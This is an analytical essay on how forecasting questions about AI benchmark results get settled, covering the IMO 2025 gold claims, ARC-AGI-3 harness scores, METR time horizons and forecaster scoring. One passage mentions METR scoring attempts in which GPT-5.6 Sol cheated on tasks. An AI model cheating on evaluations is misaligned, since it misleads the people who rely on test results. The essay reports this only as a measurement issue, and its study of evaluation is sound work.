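- The company does not set up a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each, and report whichever wins gold.

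The last condition matters because picking the best of many attempts can make a weak system look strong. If a system has a 2% chance of gold on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Christiano did allow a company to split its computers among a hundred approaches, as long as an automatic rule picked the proof to submit and everything finished within the time limit. He would also concede if a hundred companies each made an attempt and any of them succeeded. A weak system could therefore still succeed by luck, though few companies have the means to try.

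Outsiders cannot observe most of these conditions, so Christiano also decided what he would assume when evidence was missing. If a company made its attempt less than a week after the olympiad, he would trust that it had not adjusted the system, unless there were clear signs otherwise. He would be more suspicious of a longer delay, since a system that was ready beforehand had no reason to wait. If a company would not disclose how long its system ran, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume that it had exceeded the limit.

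These defaults make the question much easier to settle, but they shift its focus from what the system could do towards what its developer did in a particular week.

### How the bet ended

The market stood at 45% on 12 July 2025. A week later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and without tools. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI and given them 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold. The market then rose to 93%.

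It stayed below 100% at first because OpenAI had organised the test itself. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who declined to comment on self-reported results when the companies had not disclosed their methods in advance. He observed that the same students could do far better if their team leader gave them several days, suggested promising approaches or submitted only the best of their six solutions.

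On 21 July, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score, 35 points, for Google. This time the olympiad's own graders had marked the proofs, and its president confirmed the score. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), Google had included general tips on olympiad problems in the model's instructions. Such tips are compatible with Christiano's test if Google wrote them before seeing the problems.

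Google's result met Christiano's conditions as far as outsiders could tell, so Yudkowsky won the bet and traders who held Yes in the play-money market made a profit. The two wordings gave the same answer, so nobody had to choose between them. Manifold had cancelled a separate cash version of the market, explaining that the resolution criteria were not good enough.

Traders priced the same achievement very differently in a market with stricter resolution sources. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* lists a contract that would resolve Yes if either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize showed that an AI had won. Yes traded at 0.1 cents months after the two companies' results. Traders evidently expected the prizes' conditions to decide the outcome, the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky had wanted to leave out.

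The bet also depended on a single set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. If that is right, the ability needed for this gold medal existed some time before July. If one of the five had been harder, the same systems could have missed the medal.

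### Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same six problems

Google and OpenAI won gold with models the public could not use, and it is less clear whether a public model could also have done it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available before the contest, and MathArena tested it as soon as the problems were out. The prompt (reproduced in *MathArena*, 2025) asked for a complete proof and warned that human judges would penalise skipped steps. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the most promising one for grading. It scored 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points.

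In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got five correct solutions from the same model. Their software has Gemini write a proof, then gives it a second round of thinking to improve the draft, because the first round almost always uses up its 32,768-token limit. The software then prompts Gemini to act as an olympiad grader and list every error and gap without fixing them. Gemini revises the proof in response, and the cycle repeats. The software accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row, and it never consults an official solution.

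Huang and Yang report a score of about 85.7%. Five out of six problems would be 83.3%, so the figure presumably includes one point of partial credit on the sixth, for a total of 36 out of 42 points. They assessed the solutions themselves and published the full proofs as evidence, whereas MathArena used human judges who followed a set procedure.

A more serious weakness of the paper's first version was that its prompt suggested mathematical induction for the first problem and analytic geometry for the second. A person who knows the problems can choose a useful hint, and that choice contributes to the solution. Huang and Yang later solved both problems after removing the hints and changing nothing else in the code, though this took more computing. They concluded that the hints had only made the search more efficient. Their later success shows that the hints were not essential, but by then they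 had already seen the system work on these problems.

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro "could win gold" in July 2025 therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule | What counts | Gold? |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena's run as a fixed protocol | 31.6% | No |
| Best result published by 31 July 2025 | Five problems, two of them solved with hints | Only if hints are allowed |
| Best result published by 31 December 2025 | 85.7% without hints | Yes, if the resolver accepts Huang and Yang's grading |
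| Christiano's test | 31.6% | No |
| Capability existed, with no cut-off | 85.7% without hints | Yes, on the same condition |

The release-time rule cannot settle the question, because the problems did not exist when Google released the model. Christiano's test excludes the first pipeline result because the hints came after the problems. It would probably also exclude the later, hint-free result, since Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" and published the proofs long after his one-week grace period.

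Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July, based on MathArena's run. A trader cited Huang and Yang's paper and asked the market's creator, Lovre, to leave some time for people to try clever prompts on older models. Lovre refused, pointing to the paper's use of hints and repeated sampling. He joked that putting the solutions in the prompt and asking the model to repeat them was certain to solve all six problems.

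If the rule counts settings such as prompts written with knowledge of the answers, every model that can copy text would count as able to do everything. To be workable, the rule has to count only settings that somebody could have chosen without seeing the test.

Lovre proposed a way to check this. If exactly the same strategy later took the same models to gold or near-gold on the 2026 olympiad, he would admit his mistake and pay every Yes bettor twice what they would have won. He thought such a result extraordinarily unlikely. This is a good check because nobody writing a pipeline in 2025 could have tuned it to problems from 2026.

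MathArena ran a similar check much sooner on a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang's code became public. Their pipeline, run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Without the pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena used the same best-of-32 approach as a baseline in this comparison.

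Here the software existed before anyone saw the problems, which is much closer to what Christiano asked for. The result is strong evidence that most of the pipeline's gain does not depend on prompters knowing the answers. It does not prove that the pipeline would have won IMO gold under contest conditions, because the university contest covers different material. A judge asked for a probability would still have good reason to rate Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability in July well above MathArena's 31.6% result.

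### Paying out a judge's probability

Jacob Pfau's Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* resolves Yes if an AI system, with any amount of scaffolding, beats the Metaculus community's forecasts before 2026. If nobody demonstrates this, and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, the market resolves to Pfau's subjective probability that an existing AI could have done it.

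Pfau specified that he would judge whether one engineer, given four months to fine-tune an AI from before 2026 and build scaffolding for it, could produce a system with a better average Brier score than the community over all yes/no questions on Metaculus. The limit on engineering time makes "could have" less vague. Greenblatt's six days on ARC-AGI would fit easily within it, while a large company's year-long project would not. But the limit leaves open how skilled the engineer is, how much computing is available and whether the engineer may use methods published later.

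Suppose a trader puts the probability of a successful demonstration by the deadline at *d* and the probability of a disqualifying negative result at *n*, and expects Pfau's final credence to be *c* if neither happens. If a negative result means No, a Yes share is worth

$$V = d + (1 - d - n)\,c$$

With *d* at 10%, *n* at 20% and *c* at 80%, the share is worth 66 cents on the dollar, compared with 10 cents under a plain best-by-deadline rule. Most of the value depends on what Pfau will believe, so a trader who knows a lot about AI forecasting can lose money by misjudging Pfau.

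One trader wrote that it could be done "in principle" but that it was not clear it would be done "in practice". Anyone who holds that view should expect a No on any question that requires a demonstration. Pfau's fallback resolves Yes if the result is possible in principle, so there the same view supports buying Yes. The trader's doubt is still a good objection to the fallback itself, because an ability that nobody has elicited has not yet had any effect and is of little use to a forecaster who wants to predict what AI will actually do.

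The objection is also that a judge imagining four months of engineering may underestimate the costs, bugs and unexpected failures that come up in a real demonstration. Nobody can check the judge's credence against an outcome either. If Pfau says 70%, no later event would show that he was wrong, although a successful demonstration with a 2025 model would suggest that his number was too low.

Pfau promised not to trade in the market, which reduced one conflict of interest, though he later said he regretted the promise. He also asked for objections before he tightened the wording, and confirmed that limited fine-tuning would count. In December 2025, shortly before the market closed, it stood at 51%, a price that reflected both traders' views about AI and their guesses about Pfau's judgement.

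### Why a No never becomes final

Under backdating, one successful demonstration is enough to resolve a forecast Yes, but failed attempts can't prove a No because another prompt might work. For example, two people failed to write a prompt that worked on Wei and colleagues' list-reversal task before a third succeeded.

Failures do make a capability less likely. Suppose there is initially an even chance that a model can reach a threshold, and that if it can, people discover how within a year half of the time, and within each further year half of the remaining time. After *t* years without a demonstration, Bayes' rule gives

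$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{no demonstration}) = \frac{0.5 \times 2^{-t}}{0.5 \times 2^{-t} + 0.5} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{t}}$$

The probability falls to 33% after one year, 20% after two and 11% after three, but it never reaches zero. In practice it would probably fall more slowly. Researchers lose interest in old models, so each later year without a demonstration is weaker evidence than the first. If a developer withdraws a model, people can no longer test it, and the probability stays where it was. A question kept open until the answer was certain would never close, and reopening a closed question would mean changing scores that forecasters had already received.

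The usual remedy is to set two dates, one by which the model must exist and a later one by which somebody must show the result. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required the model to be public, or described in detail in a public paper, before the contest. Somebody had to claim the result by 1 September, and the market would stay open longer only if a claim was awaiting verification. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed one month after the contest, because its creator wanted to give companies enough time to publish, but not so much that the solutions could get into a model's training data.

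Choosing the second date involves a trade-off. An early date keeps out contaminated results but also excludes real discoveries, because a good pipeline may take months to build. If the answers never become public, as with a benchmark whose problems are hidden, the question writer can set a later date. Although a second date gives old models extra time, forecasters again have to predict whether anyone will do the work by then, not just what the models could do.

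### Why safety planners want the number anyway

Unlike someone settling a bet, people who plan for dangerous uses of AI want to know what a model could do in the hands of anyone who gets access to it, including people who have not tried yet. Suppose a company tests a model before release and finds that it cannot help with a serious cyberattack. If outsiders build a better scaffold six months later, the model may be dangerous even though the original result was accurate. The company can restrict the model if it runs only on the company's own servers, but cannot recall it if people have downloaded the weights.

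For this reason, outside reviewers who grade frontier safety frameworks look at how companies allow for later enhancements. In these documents, AI developers describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model comes close to having them. A framework that relies on a model's score at release does not account for later gains from prompting, tools and scaffolds. A company can account for them by acting at a score below the one it considers dangerous and by retesting the model as methods improve.

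Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain gives a rough size for that margin. If a planner thinks a capability becomes dangerous in models trained with an amount of computation *D*, and expects enhancements after release to have a gain of *g*, the planner should start worrying about unenhanced models at *D*/*g*. With a gain of 5, that is a fifth of *D*. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of *g*, and enhancements can combine or make one another unnecessary.

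The capability-existed rule depends on judgement and leaves its answers open to revision, which causes much less trouble in a risk assessment than in a betting market. A planner can act before the question is resolved. A 20% chance that a released model could help someone build a weapon may be reason enough for extra safeguards, even if nobody ever demonstrates the capability. The planner can also revise the estimate whenever new evidence arrives, without having to compensate anyone who acted on the old one.

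## Settling on a fixed test protocol

Under the fixed-protocol rule, the question writer names one test procedure, and finding a better one later does not change the resolution. This is the opposite extreme from the capability-existed rule, under which any prompt that somebody might find can count.

### One prompt for everybody

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* is a small example of the rule. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had posted a puzzle on Twitter that he said GPTs would never solve. It uses four tokens, A#, #A, B# and #B, arranged in a row. When the # signs of two neighbouring tokens face each other, the solver removes both tokens if their letters match and swaps them if their letters differ, so A# #B becomes #B A#. Taelin's prompt explained the rules, worked through an example and asked the model to compute a new row step by step.

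The market resolves Yes if GPT-5 can solve the puzzles "with good consistency". The prompt must be identical to Taelin's except for the last line, which contains the puzzle. Each puzzle must have at least 20 tokens, and GPT-5 may not use outside tools, for example by writing and running a Python program. If GPT-5 came with a code interpreter that nobody could switch off, the market would resolve N/A.

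One trader bought Yes because Claude Opus had already solved the puzzle. Others replied that it had needed a specialised prompt. The market's creator confirmed that GPT-5 would get only the puzzle's description and the one example, so a success with any other prompt was only indirect evidence. In January 2025 the market stood at 78%.

Another trader suspected that GPT-4's trouble came partly from its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. He replaced the four tokens with A, B, C and D and added a few instructions, and GPT-4 then made only one mistake. If he was right, Taelin's exact prompt tests both reasoning and the ability to read strings of # signs.

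The market's creator also did not specify how many puzzles GPT-5 would get, how many it had to solve, or how long it could think about each one.

### What the question writer has to fix

To get a repeatable score, a question writer has to settle most of the variables in Costa's equation in advance:

- the prompt and the software that delivers it, including what the model can remember from one step to the next;
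- the tools, such as web search or a code interpreter;
- the number of attempts, and how the tester picks one answer from several;
- the budget in tokens, money or reasoning effort;
- the grader and the pass mark;
- the version of the benchmark, and which part of it, since many have both public and hidden problems.

Someone also has to run the test. ARC Prize does this for its own puzzles because, as it explained when it introduced its verified scores, figures from developers and third parties often differ in their data and prompts. Its staff write a configuration file that sets each new model's reasoning levels and token limits, then run the test with open-source code. Under its published testing policy, a model gets no tools unless the file specifies them, and the score comes from a single run. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies, but the policy gives them no say over methods or timing.

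Even a reliable tester may publish late or not at all. For models it tests before release, ARC Prize promises results within 30 days of the release. A model that comes out on 15 December could get its official score as late as 14 January, after a year-end question has closed. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases because it has limited capacity. A question about a named model therefore needs a fallback if it relies on such a tester.

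Several questions about ARC-AGI-2 carefully specified the tester and the test set. Struct listed a contract on whether any team would reach 20% on the private evaluation set by 30 June 2025, and only scores that ARC Prize had confirmed counted. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open had a question on the winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition. It pointed forecasters to one column of the leaderboard and excluded any model that the organisers disqualified.

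Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* was based on the winning competition entry's score and resolved No on 5 December 2025. Competition entries run under strict limits on computing, so the result was weak evidence of how well the strongest commercial models could do. GPT-5.2 soon scored 52.9% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. A trader wondered whether the market might reopen because of that score, but the criteria had only ever covered competition entries.

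### Forecasting with weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for a fixed protocol and for the best available methods. They built a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

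The forecasts run in two steps. A straight line predicts a frontier model's Elo rating on Arena, the voting site, from its release date *t*. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

$$\text{Elo} = a\,t + b, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(c\cdot\text{Elo} + d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}$$

In tests on past models, this method had a root-mean-square error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date.

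For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs with their own scaffold, on 17 models. For the high-elicitation forecast they added the best public scores. The table sets both forecasts for January 2026 beside the results that the AI Digest survey recorded for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Strong elicitation | Recorded best |
|---|---|---|---|
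| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast was about 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models trained to use much more computing while they answer. They also noted that few people had yet put effort into eliciting Cybench scores, which explains why their two forecasts were so close.

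The 54% is a forecast of what the simple scaffold would score with the models of January 2026. The recorded results don't test it, because somebody would have to run those models through the same scaffold with the same limits. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, so anyone with the money could do this. But if nobody is paid to run the protocol, the question may go unanswered, and people would be tempted to use 80.9% instead, which would make a reasonable forecast look 27 points wrong.

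The choice of protocol can also shift a forecast by nearly two years. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but in January 2028 with their simple scaffold. Nearly every public score behind the earlier date comes from a different scaffold, so that trend combines better models with better software around them. Using the same simple scaffold throughout separates the two, but the forecast is then for a weaker system than people use.

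### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

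ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

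A question such as "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 75% on ARC-AGI-3?" resolves No on every Standard run and Yes on every Provider Adapter run, so it has to name the harness. It also has to name the reasoning effort, or state that the best result across all six settings counts. For example, with a threshold of 50%, Astra passes on the Standard harness at the three highest effort settings and fails at the other three.

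The budget is another problem. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to its notes, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that to run. But the cheapest run in the table cost $17,332, so a resolver who applied the written rules strictly would reject all twelve scores. On a Manifold question about reaching 85% on an ARC benchmark, a trader made this kind of argument against o3's expensive run.

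Other scores were published for the same model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's embargoed draft gave 98.6% and the live launch post 99.99%. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, posted 66% for the Standard harness. Many outlets, The Next Web among them, also compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the mismatched scores would overstate the jump between the two models by 37 points.

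### Questions that relied on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* names ARC Prize's verified leaderboard as its only source and does not mention a harness. In June 2026, traders gave this a 52% chance of happening before the end of the year. Astra passed 50% with both harnesses, so the omission did not affect the resolution. If the threshold had been 75%, the resolver would have had to choose which harness counted.

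Somebody reported scoring about 80% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fairly simple harness. ARC Prize had not verified the result, so it did not count towards a companion market, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* But in April the market's creator worried that accepting such results would reward whichever lab first submitted a harness built for the benchmark, and leaned towards counting only a relatively "plain" language model. One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively. Another wanted to leave everything to the leaderboard, arguing that ARC Prize would not run specialised scaffolds.

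ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, which makes "plain" harder to apply. The Provider Adapter was not built for these games, and any developer can use the features it relies on, but it gives the model much more help than the Standard harness does. OpenAI would probably win that market either way, since Astra passed 50% on both.

The wording matters more in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which resolves Yes if a model scores "at or above the human baseline, as evaluated by the creators". Traders had worked out that ARC Prize defined that baseline as a score of 100%. Astra's 62.7% is far below that, and even 99.9% falls short. But ARC Prize also announced that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, because it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A resolver could defend either answer. If the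 baseline were instead the average person, the target would be much lower, since OpenAI estimates that human testers score 48% on the public games.

### When the protocol changes

ARC Prize changed that human baseline while people were trading. It had compared models with the second-best human on each level, which made scores depend too much on luck, according to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In April 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. The two changes added about half a point to scores.

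The creator of the market on reaching 50% was annoyed by the scoring change because people had traded on the original meaning. He would have preferred to keep the old rules, but he adopted the new scoring because ARC Prize does not publish the results from its private games, so nobody outside could calculate the old score. A trader who held No in the market on human scores sold the position after the change.

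METR's time horizons have changed more. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, so a forecasting question also has to specify the success rate.

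In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%, from about 288 minutes to 320. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in the statistical model behind the horizons, which cut the results for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes. A question on whether the model's horizon exceeded five hours would then resolve No on the first figure, Yes on the second and No on the third, although the model had not changed and nobody had found a better prompt.

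The protocol also includes how cheating is scored. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. If the forecast question doesn't specify which, the resolver has to choose.

One of the main developers of the method, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate how precise the horizons are, so question writers should probably avoid thresholds close to the current estimate. More revisions are likely, because by February METR (2026) found even the larger task set nearly saturated and saw a need for longer tasks.

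Specifying the test version in a question helps only if the tester keeps using that version. METR's tracker still lists results from versions 1.0 and 1.1, and METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can look up Opus 4.5's original horizon or recalculate a result without the March correction. But version 1.0 covers models only up to November 2025, so a question that specifies it for a 2026 model has no published result to resolve against.

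Converting a new result back into the old units is not reliable. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant conversion factor would take about 31 systems with results on both METR versions, and only seven systems have both. He recommends that evaluators run a chosen set of weak and strong systems on both versions whenever they revise a test.

Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath raises the same difficulty for the Tier 4 score of Google's AI co-mathematician, which solved 23 of 48 problems. The tier now has 43 problems. If all of them came from the original 48 and the corrections changed none of the recorded results, Epoch dropped five problems and the co-mathematician solved between 18 and 23 of the rest, or 42% to 53%. A forecast that it would score at least 50% could resolve either way, and the range might be wider if corrected answers changed any of the recorded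 results.

A resolver can preserve the original question by estimating a score on the old version, as the creator of the Manifold market on FrontierMath was prepared to do. Using the new version is much easier, but then forecasters also need to predict how Epoch will change the test.

### Gains that a fixed protocol leaves out

A fixed protocol makes results comparable over time. When Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol scores 7.8%, the difference comes from the models, apart from noise, because everything else about the test is the same. But the score can be far from what people get out of a model in practice.

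Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% under ARC Prize's official conditions. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims the same model scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but ARC Prize's two scores for Astra show that a gap of this kind is possible.

In a comment on ARC-AGI-3, momom2 compared refusing any harness to refusing to let models write out their reasoning. The comparison is a good one, because if everyone in 2021 had agreed to measure GSM8K with prompts that asked for the answer immediately, PaLM 540B's score would have stayed at 17.9%, and the trend would not have shown a major change in how people used such models.

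According to The Decoder, Chollet replies that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent system should need no special help or hand-crafted prompts. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This argument justifies the Standard harness when the question is whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks by itself. It is weaker when the question is what companies will be able to automate, because companies can use whatever harness works.

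OpenAI made a different complaint five weeks before Astra's launch. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations. When it enabled the settings that let Sol do both, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

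OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. They also suggest that the Standard harness understates some models more than others. The gap was 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, although the two comparisons used different sets of games. A protocol that suits older models better than newer ones makes progress look slower than it is. The Standard harness can still register a large improvement, as the 55-point rise from Sol to Astra shows.

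ARC Prize responded by keeping both harnesses and labelling each result. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its developer's own features. This works for forecasters only if the question names one of the two harnesses. Testers of other benchmarks could similarly add an updated prompt and keep running the old one, which would preserve the old series but roughly double the cost of testing.

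A looser alternative is to limit the amount of help without fixing the prompt. For forecasts about 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) allowed AI systems "only a generic scaffold" for playing Pokémon, with no more help than the scaffold Anthropic's Claude had used in a public demonstration. Any team could improve its prompts within that limit. In August the blog counted the forecast as fulfilled, since Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May and another Anthropic model had finished FireRed in June in about 50 hours of play.

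Another forecast was that an AI, also using a generic harness, would match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game Slay the Spire 2. The nearest attempt used a harness built for the game, and its agents won only 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one. The author could therefore leave the forecast open without deciding how much to discount a result from a specialised harness. A stronger result with the same harness would have required that decision.

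## What each rule does to forecasters' scores

Changing the settlement rule can change which of two forecasters scores better, even if both forecasts and the model stay the same.

### One model and two forecasters

Suppose a question is about whether a hypothetical model, M, will pass 50% on some benchmark. Forecaster A answers 10% and forecaster B answers 65%. M scores 40% at release, and eleven months later a university team gets 55% from it with a new prompting method. The question resolves No under the release-time rule, and also under a fixed protocol that resembles the developer's test. It resolves Yes under the capability-existed rule, and under the best-by-deadline rule if the deadline is a year after release.

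| Forecast | Brier if No | Brier if Yes | Log score if No | Log score if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| B: 65% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | −1.050 | −0.431 |

A does much better on a No and B does much better on a Yes. The logarithmic score penalizes A's confident miss heavily, so B's lead on a Yes (1.87) is about twice A's lead on a No (0.94). Metaculus rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. On that scale, A gets +85 on a No and −232 on a Yes, while B gets −51 on a No and +38 on a Yes. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster who does worse than the others overall wins no prize money. If A and B were the only entrants and this were the only question, the settlement rule would determine which of them won the whole prize.

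A and B may agree about M and give different forecasts only because they read an unclear question differently. Suppose both think M has a 10% chance of passing 50% at release and, if it fails, a 61% chance that somebody gets it past 50% within a year. Their honest forecast is 10% under the release-time rule and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.61, or about 65%, under the one-year rule. Misreading the rule raises a forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.65 − 0.10)², or about 0.30. That increase alone is larger than 0.25, the total score from answering 50% to every question.

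GPT-4's scores on MATH spread even further than M's. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 42.2% for GPT-4 alone and 69.7% for a version that can run code. Prompting that version to check its answers with more code, then taking a vote that gave verified answers more weight, raised the score to 84.3%. A question on whether GPT-4 would pass 50% could therefore have resolved yes or no, depending on which score counted. But Zhou and colleagues describe the code-running version as an improved GPT-4, so some of the rise may come from changes to the model.

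### Did forecasters overestimate progress on MATH?

The median Metaculus forecast for the best MATH score in June 2023 was 76.3%, with a middle half from 70.71% to 79.53%. The official score was 69.6%, but two other scores could have settled the question under different rules.

The logarithmic score for a numeric question depends on the whole probability curve, which these three numbers do not give. A simpler proper score works on quantiles. If a forecaster's quantile at level τ is *q* and the outcome is *y*, the penalty is

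$$S_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

The last column adds the penalties for the two quartiles and the median, and a lower total is better.

| Score used for June 2023 | Position in the forecast | Median forecast | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6%, the official result | Below the middle half | 6.7 points too high | 6.7 |
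| 78.2%, which the rules on training data excluded | Inside the middle half | 1.9 points too low | 3.2 |
| 84.3%, published in August with code | Above the middle half | 8.0 points too low | 11.0 |

Forecasters seem to have overestimated progress if judged by the official result, but underestimated it if judged by the August one. The choice of result also affects rankings. A forecaster whose median and quartiles were all eight points higher than the Metaculus community's would have had a penalty of 18.7 on the official result, far worse than the community's, but only 2.2 on the August one.

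The code tool accounted for little of the gap between these two results. With an ordinary prompt, the code-running version scored 69.7%, almost the same as the official record. The new prompt and the vote added the remaining 14.6 points.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported the 78.2% in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a second model to rate each step of a solution, then used it to pick the best of many solutions. Its training data included labelled solutions to 4,500 of MATH's test problems, so they tested it on the remaining 500.

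The official 69.6% is also only 348 correct answers out of 500, and six more would have moved it into the middle half of the forecasts. If the problems were a random draw from a larger pool, the draw alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 2 points, nearly twice its distance to the lower quartile. The official result is therefore weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress.

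A larger miss is less likely to depend on the settlement rule. Minerva's results surprised Steinhardt's 2021 forecasters, who underestimated progress however the 2023 result is read. A claim that forecasters are biased is more convincing when it holds under every reasonable settlement rule, and a claim based on the 2023 forecast does not hold under all of them.

### Why a longer window favours high forecasts

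A later deadline cannot lower the best published score, so it never reduces the chance of a Yes. Suppose that, in each year after M's release, there is a 61% chance that somebody gets it past 50% if nobody has done so already. With the 10% chance of passing at release, the honest forecast depends on the deadline like this:

| Deadline | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|
| At release | 10% |
| Six months later | 44% |
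| One year later | 65% |
| Two years later | 86% |

In practice the chance would probably rise more slowly, since researchers move on to newer models. B can expect a better Brier score than A whenever the chance of Yes is above 37.5%, the midpoint between their forecasts. Here that is true for any deadline more than about four and a half months after release. Extending a deadline after people have forecast can only help B.

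A longer window also affects scores because a question can settle Yes at any time but can settle No only at the deadline. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole planned lifetime and counts zero for the time after an early settlement. If M's question ran for two years and settled Yes after eleven months, B would earn 38 points for those months and zero for the other thirteen, an average of about 17. If nobody found the new method, B would get −51 for the full two years.

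This keeps the score proper, though it looks unfair to B. Without the zeros, a forecaster could improve their expected score by starting close to 100%, while only a Yes can settle the question, and dropping to a low number near the end.

### The best of several runs

Running the same test again can produce a higher score by luck. Suppose each run of a model on a benchmark has a standard deviation σ around its average μ. If the noise follows the normal distribution, the expected best of *k* independent runs is

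$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_k\,\sigma$$

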